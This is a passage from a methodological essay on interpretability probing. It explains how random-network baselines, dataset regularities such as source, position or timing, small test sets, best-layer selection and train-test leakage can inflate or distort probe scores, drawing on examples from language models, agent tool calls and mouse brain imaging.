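*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns the comparison into a statistical test. The title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Standard software reported that some brain regions responded, because the analysis did not correct for testing so many regions at once. The equivalent for neural networks is a method that finds an explanation in a network with random weights.

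The test draws $B$ random versions of the network, runs the whole probing pipeline on each, and compares their scores $T_1, \dots, T_B$ with the score $T_{\text{obs}}$ of the trained network:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \geq T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B + 1}$$

The numerator is one plus the number of random networks that did at least as well as the trained one. Adding one to both the numerator and the denominator keeps the rate of false alarms at or below the chosen threshold for any number $B$ of random networks. It also means the p-value can't fall below 0.048 with 20 random networks or 0.0099 with 100. With 20, a single random network that ties with the trained one raises the p-value to 0.095. Testing many layers requires more random networks, and a Bonferroni correction over the twelve layers of BERT (a language model from 2018) at the 5 per cent level requires at least 239.

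The paper tries the test on three tasks, each with 100 random networks and ten-fold cross-validation.

Linear probes were trained to classify sentiment in 1,000 sentences from IMDb film reviews, using BERT's activations averaged over each sentence. Probes on every layer of trained BERT beat random guessing by a large margin, but no layer differed significantly from the hundred random versions of the network at the usual 5 per cent threshold. For each layer, therefore, at least five of the random networks did as well as trained BERT. The gap between the trained and random networks grew in the later layers.

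Probes tagged words by part of speech in 500 sentences from a news corpus. Only probes on the middle layers scored significantly above those on random networks, and the effects were much smaller than against a baseline that always predicts the most common tag. The paper warns against concluding that the other layers lack the information, because much of it is already available from the token embeddings and survives a pass through random layers.

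Ridge regression, a linear method that penalises large weights, was used to predict latitude and longitude from Pythia-160M's activations on place names. The input embeddings alone gave an $R^2$, the share of the variation in the coordinates that the probe explains, of about 0.45. This fell to about 0.38 after random layers. The trained layers scored slightly higher than the random ones, and by the end the difference had a $Z$ of about 25.

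A $Z$ of 25 means that the gap is 25 times the spread among the random networks. This is excellent evidence that a gap exists, but it does not measure the gap's size, because even a small gap produces a large $Z$ when the random networks all score nearly the same.

The sentiment result is not evidence that pretraining adds nothing for sentiment. In *Foundation Model's Embedded Representations May Detect Distribution Shift*, Vargas, Tsou and colleagues (2023) trained linear probes on 300 tweets and tested them on 59 others. On GPT-2 with random weights, the probe got 85.7 per cent of its training tweets right but only 57.8 per cent of the new ones. On pretrained GPT-2, it got 86.3 per cent of the new ones right. The two studies used different models, texts and ways of extracting activations, so the null result for BERT may well be specific to that set-up. The part-of-speech result is also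 hard to reconcile with Zhang and Bowman, whose untrained network fell 20 points behind with a similar number of labelled sentences.

### What exactly to randomise

The coordinates experiment randomised only the layers above the embeddings and kept the trained embeddings, so its score of 0.45 doesn't measure what the raw input contains. Nothing in the spelling of "Lyon" and "Marseille" shows that the cities are in the same country, and an embedding table has to learn that from text. The fastText vectors in Conneau and colleagues' encoders were also learned from text. Comparing a trained model with this kind of baseline shows what training the upper layers adds to the embeddings. Measuring what training as a whole adds requires randomising the embeddings too, and the difference will usually be larger.

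*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends choosing among several such baselines according to the question being studied, including resetting one block of layers, using a partly trained checkpoint, and randomly rotating the activations. Random rotation doesn't work as a baseline for a linear probe, however. It changes the coordinates but preserves distances and angles, so a probe with an ordinary penalty on the size of its weights will learn the rotated direction and get the same score. Random rotation is useful only for testing methods that depend on individual coordinates.

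Even a fully random network changes what a probe can recover from the input. Gomezjurado Gonzalez (2026) shows this in *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization*, using a task where one can work out exactly what the input reveals. She trained small transformers on one step of the Collatz sequence: halve an even number, and replace an odd number $n$ by $3n+1$. The network reads $n$ digit by digit in base 8 and writes the next number. She then used linear probes to recover various facts about the calculation from the encoder, the part of the network that reads the input. For comparison, she also ran the probes on the raw digits, represented by one indicator for each digit value at each position. The table gives the probes' accuracy in per cent.

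| What the probe receives | $n \bmod 16$ | First digit of the next number | Total carry depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw digits | 100 | 60.7 | 86.3 |
| Random encoder | 100 | 85.2 | 90.4 |
| Encoder early in training | 100 | 93.9 | 94.3 |
| Encoder late in training | 100 | 99.5 | 99.2 |

The remainder after dividing by 8 is the last digit in base 8, and the remainder after dividing by 16 needs only one more bit, from the preceding digit. A probe can therefore recover both from any network that keeps the digits distinct. On a randomly initialised Pythia-160M language model, probes recovered $n \bmod 2$, $n \bmod 4$ and $n \bmod 8$ perfectly, and $n \bmod 16$ and the next number modulo 8 with accuracies between 73 and 94 per cent. A researcher who saw only the perfect scores from a trained model could easily conclude that it had learned modular arithmetic.

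The first digit of the next number depends on carries that can run through the whole calculation. On this task, the random encoder beats the raw digits by almost 25 points. It was not trained to compute carries, but its layers combine digits in thousands of arbitrary nonlinear ways, and some of these combinations happen to help a linear probe. Engineers have long used this effect deliberately in reservoir computing, where, as Zhang and Bowman point out, they leave a random network fixed and train only a simple readout on top.

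Gomezjurado Gonzalez therefore asks for two baselines, a random network and the raw input. On the first digit, the trained encoder scores 39 points above the raw digits but only 14 above the random encoder. Those 14 points can be attributed to training, and the other 25 to the network's architecture. Reporting only the random baseline would hide how little of its score can be read directly from the input.

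The share that comes from the architecture also varies widely. In Li, Cotterell and Sachan's experiment, a linear probe on random GPT-2 reached 38.8 per cent on the real tags, while Zhang and Bowman's probe, which had a hidden layer, reached 93.7 per cent on an untrained LSTM. Both networks took ordinary text as input, so neither number can be *the* amount of part-of-speech information in English words. If the random network already scores 100 per cent, a margin of zero is not evidence that training contributed nothing, because the trained network cannot score higher whatever it has learned.

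### The data-processing argument

Pimentel and colleagues put the input view in its most general form. Let $T$ be the label, $S$ the sentence and $R$ the activations. The mutual information

$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R)$$

is the number of bits by which knowing the activations reduces uncertainty about the label. The data-processing inequality is a basic theorem of information theory which states that processing can lose information but never create it. The activations are a function of the sentence, so $I(T;R) \leq I(T;S)$. If every sentence also has its own activations, one could in principle work backwards from them to the sentence, and the inequality must hold in the other direction too. The two quantities are then equal.

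Pimentel and colleagues assumed that BERT gives different sentences different vectors, because there are only countably many sentences and uncountably many possible vectors. Nikolaou and colleagues have since proved nearly the same property for decoder-only models.

On this account it makes little sense to ask whether activations contain syntax, because they contain exactly as much as the text. Pimentel and colleagues propose comparing them with a control function $c$, which deliberately throws some information away. Their examples reduce each activation vector to the identity of its word, and then look up a fixed vector for that word. The gain is what the original activations offer beyond this:

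$$\mathcal{G} = I(T;R) - I(T;c(R)) = H(T \mid c(R)) - H(T \mid R)$$

In practice, they train one probe on the activations and another on the fixed word vectors, then subtract the first probe's loss from the second's.

One study compared probes on multilingual BERT with probes on fastText vectors in eleven languages. In English, the uncertainty about a word's part-of-speech tag is 3.61 bits before probing. The fastText probe leaves 0.39 bits and the BERT probe leaves 0.23, so BERT's gain is 0.16 bits, or 4.4 per cent of the total. BERT did better than fastText on these tags in only five of the eleven languages. It did better in all eleven on the grammatical relation between two words, but by at most 12 per cent, in English.

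These percentages make BERT look worse than it is because they are shares of the initial uncertainty, most of which the word alone removes. BERT removes about 40 per cent of the uncertainty that fastText leaves about English parts of speech, and about 55 per cent for grammatical relations. Both calculations are correct, but dividing by the uncertainty that fastText leaves comes closer to measuring what context contributes.

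Unlike a control task, a control function changes the activations and leaves the labels alone. According to Belinkov, Zhu and Rudzicz showed in 2020 that the criteria based on the two are almost equivalent, in theory and in experiments.

### If training adds no information, what does it add?

The data-processing argument applies to random networks as well as trained ones, which is a problem for the view it supports. If both kinds of network give every sentence its own activations, both contain all the information in the sentence, and training has added none. The margin over a random network, which is supposed to be the finding of interest, would then have to be zero.

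It plainly isn't zero, and the reason is that probes are imperfect. A probe's average loss splits into three parts:

$$\text{loss} = H(T) - I(T;R) + D$$

Here $D$ is the probe's own error, the average distance (a Kullback–Leibler divergence) between the probabilities it gives and the true ones. For a trained and a random network that read the same texts, the first two terms are identical. The whole difference in loss must therefore come from $D$:

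$$\text{loss}_{\text{random}} - \text{loss}_{\text{trained}} = D_{\text{random}} - D_{\text{trained}}$$

So the margin measures how much easier training has made it for this kind of probe to find the label. Ease of extraction also explains the negative gains in Pimentel and colleagues' results. In Turkish, BERT appeared to contain 0.13 bits less information about parts of speech than word vectors did, which the theory rules out. They attribute this to the finite training set, which made the label harder for the probe to extract from BERT.

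Critics of the data-processing argument reply that probing was always meant to measure how easily information can be extracted. An encrypted letter contains the same information as the original, but it is less informative to a reader without the key. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) makes the same distinction. Each set of hidden states comes from exactly one text, but computing that text efficiently is hard. The later layers of a network are similarly limited, since they have only a fixed number of operations in which to use what earlier layers pass on.

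This reply seems right to methodologists on both sides, including Pimentel and colleagues, so the open question is how to measure ease. One candidate is Voita and Titov's description length. Its online version adds up a probe's errors as the labelled data grow, so it reflects both the 3-point gap and the 20-point gap in Zhang and Bowman's table. *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization* reports a similar pattern to Zhang and Bowman's. Gomezjurado Gonzalez froze an encoder and trained a new decoder, the part that produces the answer, on top of it. With 1,000 training numbers, the decoder reached 96 per cent accuracy on a trained encoder and 27 per cent on a random one. With 50,000, both passed 98 per cent. She tried only one learning rate, so a random encoder might do better under other settings.

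Any such measure depends on the probe, because what is easy for a probe with two hidden layers may be impossible for a linear probe. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) still describes the preference for simple probes as disputed. The margin over a random network is therefore specific to the probe and the amount of data used, and a paper that reports it should give both.

Even when the margin is large, the probe may be reading something other than deception. Suppose the deceptive prompts in a dataset are all slightly longer than the honest ones. A random network preserves some of that difference, which raises the baseline. But a trained network may represent length more cleanly, which would widen the margin for a reason unrelated to deception. Comparing the two networks corrects for the length difference only to the extent that the probe can read it as easily from the random network.

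## The view that the baseline exposes regularities in the data

The deceptive prompts in that example are longer because of how the dataset was assembled, so the difference would be there whatever network or probe a researcher used. Most datasets contain regularities like this. Their items come from a few sources and follow a few templates, often with the same fields in the same places, and the events they record tend to happen in the same order. Randomising one part of an experiment breaks some of the links between these regularities and the label but keeps others. The regularities that still predict the label are leftover structure.

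Only the global shuffle breaks every link between the items' traits and their labels. If a randomisation keeps the real labels on the real items, or keeps each group's share of labels, any trait that still reaches the probe can raise the score. On this view, a high baseline reveals regularities in the dataset. This is usually unwelcome, because the probe on the trained network has access to the same regularities, and they may account for much of its score.

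### A probe that reads only the source

Suppose a researcher builds a dataset for a deception probe from two sources of equal size. 80 per cent of the transcripts from a role-playing game are deceptive, compared with 20 per cent of the customer-service chats. She shuffles the labels within each source and trains a probe on the result.

Each item's label is now unrelated to its content, but 80 per cent of the game transcripts are still labelled "deceptive". A probe that can distinguish the two sources can therefore reach 80 per cent accuracy by labelling every game transcript deceptive and every chat honest.

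The AUROC comes out the same. This probe gives all game transcripts one score and all chats a lower one. Draw one item labelled deceptive and one labelled honest at random. The deceptive item comes from the game with probability 0.8, and the honest one from the chats with probability 0.8, so there are three cases:

- The deceptive item is from the game and the honest one from the chats (0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64). The probe ranks them correctly.
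- Both are from the same source (0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32). They tie, which counts half.
- The deceptive item is from the chats and the honest one from the game (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04). The probe ranks them wrongly.

The AUROC is therefore 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80. After a global shuffle, about half the examples from each source have each label, and the same probe scores 0.50. Both shuffles are valid, and the difference of 0.30 between their AUROCs measures how much knowing the source improves the score.

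For any number of groups and classes, the best accuracy that group membership allows is

$$A_{\text{group}} = \sum_g w_g \max_k p_{gk}$$

where $w_g$ is the share of all items that belong to group $g$, and $p_{gk}$ is the share of class $k$ inside that group. This is the majority-class figure worked out separately for each group and then averaged. It can never be lower than the majority share of the whole dataset, and it is often much higher.

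A probe can gain accuracy from the source even if it sometimes misidentifies it. If it identifies the source correctly with probability $a$, its accuracy in the example is $0.8a + 0.2(1-a)$, which is 74 per cent when $a$ is 0.9. An untrained network may separate the sources less cleanly than a trained one, so it can give a lower baseline on the same data.

Shuffling labels within each source fails completely if every deceptive item comes from the game and every honest one from the chats. All the labels within a source are then identical, so the baseline equals the real score, and this kind of relabelling can't separate deception from role-play.

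Recognising a group helps only if the group reappears in the test data. The people in the EEG study did not reappear, but sources, templates and positions recur in every new batch of items, so a grouped split that holds out whole conversations does not remove a cue that every conversation shares.

### Fixed fields

A single field can have the same effect as a source. Suppose a company's support tickets are split equally among five topics, and each ticket has a number in its header, such as 4-20718, whose first digit is the department that handles it. In 90 per cent of tickets, that digit matches the topic. A researcher probes a model for the topic, then builds a baseline by scrambling the words of each message. She leaves the header unchanged because she sees no language in it that needs scrambling.

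Nominal chance is 20 per cent, but a probe can score 90 per cent on the scrambled tickets by using only the first digit of the ticket number. Replacing every ticket number with a fresh one from the same department would not lower the score, because the first digit would stay the same. Shuffling the topics among tickets that share a first digit would not lower it either, because 90 per cent of the tickets in each group would still have the same topic. Only shuffling the topics across all the tickets brings the score down to 20 per cent.

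People easily skim past this kind of cue, but a linear probe can use it as long as the five digits differ along some direction in the activations. They usually do, even in an untrained network.

### Tool calls that follow a script

*Tool-Call Dependency Structure is Linearly Decodable in LLM Agent Residual Streams* (Sun and Kazakov, 2026) contains nearly all of these effects, and it is unusually good because it includes the controls that reveal them. Sun and Kazakov used the open model Qwen3-32B as a customer-service agent for a simulated shop. The agent calls tools, which are functions that look up a customer, fetch an order or cancel it. Later calls often need something that an earlier call returned, such as an order number. Sun and Kazakov asked whether the model's activations represent these dependencies.

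They collected 105 trajectories, each the record of one customer's case, and listed all 1,129 pairs of an earlier and a later call. A pair counts as dependent if at least four consecutive characters of the first call's output reappear in the second call's arguments. The probe is a logistic regression on the activations just after each of the two calls, averaged over seven layers. They tested it on each trajectory after training it on the other 104.

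| What the classifier receives | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Trained network's activations | 0.869 |
| Trained network's activations, labels shuffled globally (average of 500) | 0.491 |
| Untrained network's activations | 0.755 |
| Five numbers describing position | 0.792 |
| Position and the names of the two tools | 0.823 |
| Position, tool names and a measure of shared text | 0.830 |

The first two rows alone look excellent. The probe scores 0.869, and the shuffled baseline scores 0.491, close to the expected 0.5. Sun and Kazakov call this baseline a Hewitt–Liang control, but it is a global shuffle.

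The untrained network scores 0.755 even though it has learned nothing about customers or orders. The last three rows explain this score. They are format-only baselines, which are classifiers that receive surface features of the input and nothing from the network. The five position numbers are the place of each call in the sequence, the distance between the two calls, the total number of calls, and the second call's place as a fraction of that total. A classifier given only these numbers, and none of the conversation's words, scores higher than the untrained network.

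Probes score above chance on the randomised baselines because the shop's cases follow much the same steps. The agent finds the customer, fetches an order, then modifies or cancels it. It cannot cancel an order before it has found one. The links between calls therefore vary little from case to case, and a classifier that knows it is looking at the first and second calls, for example, can make a good guess about whether one feeds the other.

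An untrained network passes on some of this information about position. At its embedding layer, before attention has mixed in any preceding text, the probe scores only 0.533. Sun and Kazakov attribute the higher scores at later layers to rotary position encoding, a standard way to make attention depend on the distance between tokens. The preceding text that attention mixes in probably also helps the probe tell late calls from early ones. When they gave the probe both the untrained activations and the five position numbers, it scored 0.738, below the 0.792 from position alone. So there is no sign that the untrained network contributes anything useful beyond position. With 10,240 numbers per pair and only 1,129 pairs, the activations seem mostly to have added noise.

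### What remains after position

The trained network does add information beyond position. A probe given both the activations and the position numbers scores 0.869, which is 0.0775 more than position alone, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.032 to 0.127. This comparison is an instance of conditional probing, which measures what activations add to a predictor that already has the baseline's features. The probe covers 74 per cent of the distance from 0.5 to a perfect score, but only 37 per cent of the distance from the position-only score to a perfect score.

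The remainder of 0.0775 shows that the activations help to predict dependencies beyond those five numbers. It doesn't show that they represent a dependency graph, because the activations may be supplying other surface facts, such as tool names. Adding tool names to the baseline cuts the remainder to 0.041. Sun and Kazakov also compared pairs only within groups that involve the same two tools. Across 23 such groups, the probe still ranked the pairs with an AUROC of 0.774. This is good evidence that tool names alone don't explain the probe's performance, though position can still vary within a group.

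The baseline with shared text leaves a similar gap of 0.039. Its score of 0.830 is a lower limit on what surface features can achieve, though Sun and Kazakov treat it as a ceiling. Their rule defines a dependency by shared text, so an exact comparison of the two strings would score 1.0. Their classifier scores lower because it uses a coarser measure of overlap.

The remainder also depends on the labelling rule. Under a stricter rule, which counts only complete identifiers passed from one call to the next, the position baseline falls to 0.658 and the activations add 0.289, which would be a much stronger result. But the main analysis has 286 dependent pairs, while the appendix counts 414 under the original rule and 312 under the stricter one, which it describes as a subset. Since 312 pairs can't be a subset of 286, the two analyses evidently start from different labels, and it is unclear how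 comparable their remainders are.

Sun and Kazakov offer a further argument that the probe detects the structure of the task. When they altered an identifier in a tool's output and ran the agent again, the accuracy of the probe's predicted dependency graph hardly changed (an effect size of 0.06). When they replaced an output with an empty result, which forced the agent to change its plan, the predicted graph changed a great deal (0.87). But a classifier given only the positions and tool names would produce the same pattern, since its predictions would change with the plan but not with the identifier.

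A second version of this test is more convincing. On another benchmark, ComplexFuncBench, Sun and Kazakov replayed a fixed series of calls, so changing the outputs could not change the calls that followed. Swapping an identifier again had almost no effect (0.02), and emptying an output again had a large one (0.70). Position cannot explain this difference, but the size of the disturbance might, since an empty result changes the text far more than a swapped identifier does. Sun and Kazakov acknowledge that they did not match the two changes for size.

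They also ran the probe on benchmarks whose scripts vary in rigidity, this time on the harder question of whether one call depends on another indirectly, through calls in between. On ToolHop, position alone scores 0.805 and the activations add 0.161. On ComplexFuncBench, position scores 0.872 and the activations add 0.060. On TaskBench, where the model writes out its whole plan at once, the probe scores 0.888, but position scores 0.891 and the activations add nothing detectable. If a paper had reported only the TaskBench probe and a global shuffle, its result would have been as impressive as the one from the shop, but it would have had no evidence that the activations held anything beyond the order of the calls.

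### Positions in a sequence

With artificial tasks, one can calculate exactly how accurately position alone predicts the label, and check whether a control probe matches that accuracy exactly. *Refit the Probe* does this for three tasks in which a small network reads a sequence of 40 symbols and tracks a changing state. The control probes are trained on swapped label sequences, which keep the usual mix of labels at each position. The table gives accuracies in per cent.

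| Task | Classes | Equal guessing | Guessing from position | Control probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd or even count | 2 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 49.8–50.2 |
| Reordering three objects ($S_3$) | 6 | 16.7 | 17.7 | 17.5–17.9 |
| Number of open brackets | 11 | 9.1 | 24.2 | 24.2–24.3 |

In the first task, the count is equally likely to be odd or even at every position, so knowing the position doesn't help predict it. In the second, the state always starts from the original order, and each symbol either swaps two objects or rotates all three. After one symbol, only two of the six orders are possible, each with probability one half. After two symbols, four are possible, each with probability one quarter. By about the tenth symbol, all six are almost equally common. Averaged over 40 positions, guessing the most common order at each position should be right 18.1 per cent of the time, and guessing each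 order as often as it occurs at that position should be right 17.8 per cent of the time. The paper's figure of 17.7 per cent is close to the second.

The gap is much larger in the bracket task. The sequence has to begin with an opening bracket and close everything by the end, so the depth at the first and last positions is certain. Every symbol changes the depth by exactly one, so the depth is even after an even number of symbols and odd after an odd number. This rules out about half of the eleven classes at any position. The control probes learned only which depths are common at each point in the sequence, but their accuracy was more than two and a half times the one-in-eleven chance rate, which a researcher might mistake for evidence of memorisation.

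Such an exact calculation isn't possible for natural text, but the same control is. Mehrafarin and Konstas ran two position controls on chain-of-thought states. The first used arbitrary labels to test whether a linear probe can recognise positions at all. The second shuffled labels within each position to test how much that recognition helps to predict success. The second control can score near 0.5 either because the probe cannot read the position or because success rates hardly differ between positions.

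The reported averages for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.62 and 0.55, conceal wide variation between tasks. Subtracting the published selectivities from the probes' scores shows that the within-position control ranges from 0.50 on a task about the order of seven objects to 0.70 on multistep arithmetic. The real probe scores 0.88 on multistep arithmetic, so position could account for about half of its lead over 0.5. The arithmetic questions all have the same form, and their chains of reasoning probably follow a common template. The real probe still scores well above the control on this task, and it scores above the control in all 50 combinations of model and task at the reported layers. One of those leads means little, because the probe for Qwen 2.5 7B scores 0.52 on questions about causal judgement, below the 0.55 that arbitrary position labels reach on the same states.

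### Mice that share a clock

The effect also occurs outside language. In *Cross-Subject Modeling for Widefield Calcium Imaging via Atlas-Aligned Spatiotemporal Tokenization*, Hosseini, Erturk and colleagues (2026) predicted the behaviour of mice from video of fluorescence across the brain surface. To find the chance level, they shuffled the behaviour within each session a thousand times, keeping the brain recordings fixed, and fitted a linear decoder each time. They scored the decoder by $R^2$, for which nominal chance is zero.

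One of their two datasets comes from a lever-pulling task in which the timing of behaviour varies from trial to trial, and its shuffled score was about zero. The other comes from a visual decision task with a fixed schedule, and its shuffled score was 0.235 for the mice whose data they used to fit decoders and 0.113 for other mice.

The reason is easy to write down. Let $b_{it}$ be the behaviour in trial $i$ at time $t$, and split it into the average over trials and the rest:

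$$b_{it} = m_t + e_{it}$$

Exchanging whole trials scrambles the individual part $e_{it}$, but leaves the average $m_t$ exactly where it was. If every mouse responds about five seconds into the trial, it still does so after the shuffle. Brain activity also follows the timetable, so a decoder can read the time from it and predict the average behaviour for that moment. Its $R^2$ is then

$$R^2_{\text{time}} = \frac{\text{Var}(m_t)}{\text{Var}(b_{it})}$$

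which is the share of all variation that the timetable accounts for. Hosseini and colleagues give the shared time axis as the reason for the positive score and call the baseline conservative.

Subtracting the shuffled baselines changes how their two datasets compare. With real labels, their network reaches 0.512 on the visual task and 0.340 on the lever task, so behaviour seems much easier to decode in the visual task. But the gains over the shuffled baselines are 0.278 for the visual task and 0.341 for the lever task. Even this comparison may overstate the gain on the visual task, because the shuffled figures come from a simple linear decoder on compressed images. The network might decode the timetable better, which would raise its baseline.

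### Does a clean global shuffle settle the matter?

A score that falls to 0.5 when the labels are shuffled rules out some artefacts, but many papers cite it in one line as proof that the result cannot be an artefact at all. The shuffle tests the pipeline. It can catch a scoring error or some kinds of leakage between folds that would produce a high score even with meaningless labels.

The shuffled baseline cannot detect a cue that predicts the true labels, because shuffling breaks the labels' link to that cue and to everything else. In the two-source example, a probe that reads only the source scores 0.80 on the real labels, and a probe that detects deception perfectly scores 1.00. Both score 0.50 after a global shuffle, so the shuffled score cannot distinguish them.

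A small p-value does not change this. It shows that the probe's success is not luck, but a script's success would not be luck either. None of the 500 shuffles in Sun and Kazakov's study scored above 0.565, far below the probe's 0.869. But the five position numbers score 0.792, so they would easily pass the same test.

Even a within-group shuffle misses cues that vary inside the groups. For example, Ben-Ami, Cohen and Baskin (2026), in *Have I Seen Enough?*, probed models that answer questions about videos for "readiness", or whether the part of the video that contains the answer has appeared yet. In some of their experiments, the model sees longer and longer clips, each starting at the beginning of the video. The longer the clip, the more likely it includes the evidence, so elapsed time itself predicts readiness. The table gives AUROCs for the three datasets on which they compared the probe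 with a clock in this format.

| Dataset | Labels shuffled within groups | Elapsed time alone | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| NExT-GQA | 0.502 | 0.633 | 0.733 |
| ST-Evidence | 0.484 | 0.628 | 0.722 |
| ST-Evidence-Gen | 0.578 | 0.722 | 0.827 |

On the first two datasets, the shuffled baseline scores about 0.5, as it should, but a predictor that uses only the time within the video gets more than halfway from 0.5 to the probe's score. Shuffling labels among earlier and later moments of the same video breaks their link with time, so the baseline can't show that time matters.

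Time can matter far more than this. In experiments with short clips of equal length, Ben-Ami and colleagues first took all the "not ready" clips from before the evidence, and a clock alone scored 0.950. When they took them from both sides of the evidence, the clock's score fell to 0.527, but the probe's fell only from 0.919 to 0.874. The probe's drop was about a tenth of the clock's, and across seven models the proportion ranged from 9 to 23 per cent. If the probe had tracked only time, its score would have fallen as far as the clock's. So the probe apparently made little use of time, even though time was an almost perfect cue in the first set of clips.

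### When is a regularity a problem?

That last result points to a weakness in this explanation. A high format-only baseline proves that a regularity is sufficient to reach a given score, but not that the probe relied on it. Two classifiers can both reach 0.80 on the same dataset and agree on few of the difficult items. Someone who finds that position predicts the label has a rival explanation for the probe's score, but still has to test it against the data, as Ben-Ami and colleagues did with their clock.

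A second reply is that the regularity may be part of the property being measured. An agent has to find an order before it can cancel it, so the script in Sun and Kazakov's data exists because of the dependencies they study. Mice respond at a certain point in the trial because the task requires a response then. Treating everything predictable from position or time as contamination would discard part of what the researchers wanted to measure.

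This is right, but how far it applies depends on the claim. The timetable can legitimately support a claim that a mouse's behaviour is predictable from its brain activity, but it has to be removed to support a claim that the activity reflects what this mouse did in this trial. Sun and Kazakov make the second kind of claim, that the model encodes which call supplies which. A record of how far the conversation has got would not encode that, even if it predicted the dependencies perfectly.

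This explanation could also account for any probe score, because someone could always propose another regularity. Position explains part of Sun and Kazakov's result, and tool names explain a little more. The explanation is testable only when it specifies a regularity and predicts a score. It does both for the three tasks in *Refit the Probe*, where the control probes score as predicted.

The within-group shuffle for ST-Evidence-Gen scores 0.578, while most shuffles in the same study score within 0.02 of 0.5. Leftover structure could well be the cause. Questions in this dataset have between one and eleven separate pieces of evidence, and a video counts as ready from the first piece onwards, so questions with many pieces probably have a larger share of ready moments. A within-group shuffle preserves these shares, and a probe may be able to infer from a question's wording whether it has many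 pieces. But nobody has calculated what score these shares would allow, so an error in computing the baseline is still a possible explanation.

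## The view that chance was computed wrongly

Whether a baseline of 0.578 needs any explanation depends first on the size of the test set. Suppose the activations carry nothing about the label, and the test set contains $n_1$ positive and $n_0$ negative items. The AUROC still varies around 0.5 by luck, with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{n_1 + n_0 + 1}{12\, n_1 n_0}}$$

The standard deviation is 0.058 with 50 items of each class, so a score of 0.578 is unremarkable. It falls to 0.018 with 500 of each, which puts the same score more than four standard deviations above chance. The formula also assumes that items are independent, but moments from the same video are not, so the real spread is probably wider.

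The usual chance levels, 0.5 for AUROC and $1/K$ for accuracy, apply to an idealised experiment with unlimited independent test items and a single probe chosen in advance. Real experiments often have a few hundred related items and dozens of layers to choose from, so their chance level can be several points above or below the nominal one. On the statistical view, researchers should calculate the chance level for their own experiment before they theorise about what the probe reads.

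### Luck in a small test set

Someone who guesses by tossing a coin gets 50 of 100 balanced test items right on average, with a standard deviation of 5. They get at least 59 right 4.4 per cent of the time. With only 20 items, they get at least 14 right, or 70 per cent, 5.8 per cent of the time.

Neuroscientists know this problem well, because they often have few recordings from each person. *Promises, Pitfalls, and Basic Guidelines for Applying Machine Learning Classifiers* cites a 2015 paper by Combrisson and Jerbi, in which classifiers reached up to 70 per cent accuracy on small two-class datasets with uninformative labels. Combrisson and Jerbi proposed using the binomial distribution, which gives the probability of each number of correct guesses by chance, to set the significance threshold. *Machine learning and EEG can classify passive viewing of discrete categories* applies their method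 to brain recordings. With 200 trials and two classes, accuracy must exceed 56 per cent to be significant at the 5 per cent level, and 61 per cent at the 0.1 per cent level.

It's easy to set a significance threshold slightly too low. *See, Hear, or Feel*, a study of a brain–computer interface with four choices, calculates thresholds of 33.3 per cent for 72 trials and 44.4 per cent for 18, well above the nominal chance level of 25 per cent. It counts scores equal to these thresholds (24 of 72, or 8 of 18) as significant, when a score should have to exceed them. A guesser gets at least 24 of 72 about 7 per cent of the time and at least 8 of 18 about 6 per cent of the time, so the test is a little more lenient than the stated 5 per cent.

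### Choosing the best layer

Researchers usually train a probe on every layer and report the best result. The more layers they try, the higher the best accuracy is likely to be by chance. The table shows the best probe's expected accuracy, in per cent, when the two classes are equally common, no layer carries information about them, and the layers' errors are independent.

| Test items | One layer | Best of 4 | Best of 10 | Best of 40 |
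|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50.0 | 55.1 | 57.7 | 60.8 |
| 400 | 50.0 | 52.6 | 53.8 | 55.4 |
| 1,600 | 50.0 | 51.3 | 51.9 | 52.7 |

With 100 items and 40 such layers, at least one layer reaches 59 per cent in about 84 experiments out of 100.

Real layers are not independent, because each one adds to the output of the layer before, so 40 layers may count as only a few independent ones. Noël estimated this effective number for 15 models whose evaluation-awareness scores Chaudhary and colleagues had published, and got values from 4.0 to 44.5. At the median, selection alone accounts for 30 per cent of the published score. Correcting for this only lowers the correlation between score and model size, which was Chaudhary and colleagues' main claim, from 0.600 to 0.561, because selection inflates the scores of small and large models by similar amounts.

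A researcher can measure the effect of selection by shuffling the labels once, running the probe on every layer with those shuffled labels, and keeping the best score. Repeating this many times gives the chance distribution for a best-layer score. This method accounts for the correlation between layers, whereas a Bonferroni correction ignores it and is stricter than necessary. *Spatial frequency supports the emergence of categorical representations in visual cortex* does something similar for brain recordings, shuffling the labels 1,000 times for each person and comparing the real accuracy with the maximum across all tests. In the medical-question experiment, the shuffled AUROC averaged 0.488 across layers but reached 0.622 at the best one, so the right baseline for a best-layer score is 0.622.

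A probe result from a small dataset can still be informative. In *From Behavior to Mechanism*, Jalal-Kamali (2026) probed Llama-3.3-70B to predict whether it would answer a request or ask a clarifying question. There were 8,192 activations per prompt and only 100 prompts, so a probe could fit the training data perfectly even without any signal. Jalal-Kamali chose the penalty on large weights by a second round of cross-validation inside each training set, then reran the whole procedure on 200 label shuffles for each of 20 layers. The best layer reached a balanced accuracy of 0.866. The p-values are for single layers and do not correct for choosing the best of 20, but a correction would make little difference. With 42 prompts in one class and 58 in the other, chance scores have a standard deviation of about 0.05, and the best of 20 independent layers would average about 0.59 by chance.

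Selection can also happen before anyone looks at layers. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026), a comparison across 2,047 datasets, notes that reporting the best cross-validated score among several models selects on the validation data. The same applies to a researcher who tries several token positions or ways of averaging activations and reports the best one.

### Related items on both sides of the split

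A larger test set reduces the effects of luck and selection but does not remove leakage, where information about the test items gets into training. Leakage often happens because a random split puts related items in both the training and test sets.

*Scoring Without the Engine* (2026) shows how large the effect can be in models that predict how AI search engines rank sources. The original evaluation divided its records at random, and each record was one query on one engine. Since the same queries went to several engines, most of them ended up in both training and test data. A probe that could not see the query scored 0.485 under this split, but only 0.065 when the split kept all the records for a query together. A ridge regression, which is much less flexible, only fell from 0.401 to 0.379. The leak also made the full model's features beyond simple text patterns look unnecessary. A model that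 used only those patterns came within 0.04 of the full model under the random split, but was 0.16 behind under the corrected one.

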